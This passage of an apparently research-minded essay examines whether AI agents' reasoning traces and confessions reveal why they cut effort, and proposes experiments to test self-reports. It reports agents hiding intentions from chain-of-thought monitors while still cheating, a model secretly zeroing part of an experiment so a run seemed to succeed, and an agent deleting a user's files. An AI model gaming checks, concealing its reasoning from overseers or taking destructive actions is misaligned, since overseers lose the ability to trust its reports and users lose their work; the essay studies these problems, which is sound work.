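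A model's written reasoning can still omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) summarises a Google DeepMind study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model can't do the task without it. A model that has to plan a ten-step repair will probably write the plan down, but it can stop working without a plan, just by sending a final message. Whatever leads an agent to stop after three pages may therefore never appear in its reasoning, even if its reasoning about peat is complete and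 honest.

Training can make an agent's stated reasons less reliable. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that mild pressure on the reasoning improved agents' behaviour, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while they kept cheating. If a developer penalised every remark such as "this is tedious, so I'll skip the rest", the agent would probably stop making the remarks before it stopped skipping work.

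A penalty that doesn't target honesty can also have this effect. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a task in which a model had to track coin flips. A length penalty that conflicted with the task led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was doing. Developers use length penalties to control effort, so training an agent to work less could also make it harder to tell from its reasoning why it worked less.

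Newer models may need less written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that monitoring reasoning is substantially less effective for OpenAI's Astra than for the earlier Sol, because Astra can do more without writing and has more control over what it writes.

For these reasons, researchers test written reasoning as they would any other explanation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes intervention tests among its three kinds of evaluation. To apply such a test to effort, an experimenter could shorten an agent's runs in a known way, such as making its search tool return poor results, and see whether a reader of the reasoning could identify what had been changed.

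### Confessions under questioning

Many users skip such tests and question the agent instead. During the dispute over Claude in November 2026, some treated its admissions of error as evidence of sabotage. The developer Drew Breunig objected in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) that "asking a model doesn't prove anything". A model will almost always apologise when an unhappy user confronts it, even if it made a good choice. Breunig suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after the model has done excellent work.

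A confession is evidence only if guilty agents confess more often than innocent ones. Suppose that 20% of an agent's runs cut corners, and that under pressure it confesses after 95% of those runs and after 90% of the others. A confession then raises the probability that it cut corners from 20% to 21%. (These rates are invented, but if Breunig is right that models almost always apologise, the real ones can't be far apart.)

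Pressing an agent can also do damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that spoil correct work after a false accusation. *XYEval* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, finds that agents can also follow a user's bad advice even when they have the tools to check it. An agent that wrongly admits to a thin search may then fill a sound report with weak sources.

The best reply to Breunig is that an agent's confession can suggest where to look. Breunig accepts this and calls asking the agent a good tactic, one that usually turns up some stray piece of context from hundreds of lines earlier. In transcripts that Anthropic published, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced part of it with zeros, so that the run only appeared to succeed. It disclosed the change when someone asked it directly to attest to what it had done. A reader of the code could then confirm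 the zeros without trusting the model's account.

An admission is therefore useful when it includes a detail that someone can check. In 2026, an agent deleted a law professor's files and wrote that it had done so "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The professor can confirm that the files are gone, but there is no obvious test for "carelessness", and the word doesn't identify anything to fix. If the agent had blamed a particular instruction, the professor could have removed it and rerun the task on copies of the files.

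The way a user asks also matters. It is better to ask first which instructions or results led the agent to stop, and to express any disappointment afterward. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message, so that the record predates the pressure. As a control, a user can also accuse the agent of skipping a page that the log shows it opened. If the agent confesses to that as well, its other confessions are very weak evidence.

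### When a self-report adds evidence

These experiments suggest treating an agent's account of its motive as additional evidence if it predicts new behaviour better than an observer with the same information can, stays the same when the question is reworded, and changes when the real cause changes.

The observer is meant to remove the problem that Nisbett and Wilson found in people. If another model can give the same explanation after reading the same prompt and log, the agent's explanation may be a sensible guess, but it adds nothing to what we could infer from the prompt and log. Song and colleagues' results show that the observer should be as similar to the agent as possible. The prediction has to be about new runs, because an account of a finished run can simply restate the log.

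An agent that writes "I found this topic less interesting" after a single short run on peat fires gives a poor explanation of its effort, because it is comparing topics when it has researched only one in that conversation. Its log also shows that it opened only three pages, and anyone who saw that log might guess that the reader had been bored. A researcher can test whether the agent is making the same guess by showing it an edited log, in which it opened three pages on tidal power and thirty on peat fires. If the agent now says that tidal power was the dull topic, it is inferring its interest from the log.

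To test whether an agent's self-reports help predict its effort, a researcher can ask it to rate its interest in 40 new topics before it works on them, and ask a similar model to forecast how many pages the agent will open for each. Suppose the forecasts explain 45% of the variation in pages opened. If adding the agent's ratings raises this to 47%, the ratings contribute almost nothing, and with 40 topics the increase could easily be chance. If adding them raises it to 60%, the ratings contain information that the forecasts lack. Correlations between reported motivation and effort, such as those Nahum and colleagues found, cannot show whether the reports add such information, because they include no forecasts from another model for comparison.

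Testing the effect of wording takes less work. The researcher can ask the agent which topic it found more engaging, which it would drop if it had to, and how tedious each was. It also helps to tell half the copies of the agent that they seemed fascinated by peat fires, and the other half that they seemed bored. If both halves agree with what they were told, their answers reflect how the question was worded.

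The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The researcher could keep the topic the same and have the search tool withhold its useful pages until the third query. An agent that still blames a lack of interest fails the test, because the tool caused the drop in effort. Blaming poor results would be correct, but any reader of the log could give the same answer, so a convincing test needs a cause that leaves no trace in the text.

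Researchers could use Plunkett and colleagues' method to test whether an agent's stated interest in a subject reflects how long it tends to search on it. They could train several copies of a small model to search longer on subjects picked at random for each copy, without using words such as "interesting" in the training. One copy might learn to search longer on peat fires than on tidal power, and another the reverse. The researchers would then ask each copy, before it began any work, which subjects interested it. If the copies named their own subjects more accurately than the original model could guess them, "I found this topic less interesting" would carry information about the agent. Plunkett and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to work for choices between options, but Binder and colleagues' failure on longer answers is a reason to doubt that it would work for an hour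 of searching.

Even then, "interesting" would mean only that the model tends to keep searching on subjects of this kind. That tendency could have come from its training data, its practice on similar tasks or its expectation of success. The model would need to pass the same tests again before anyone relied on its explanation of the cause.
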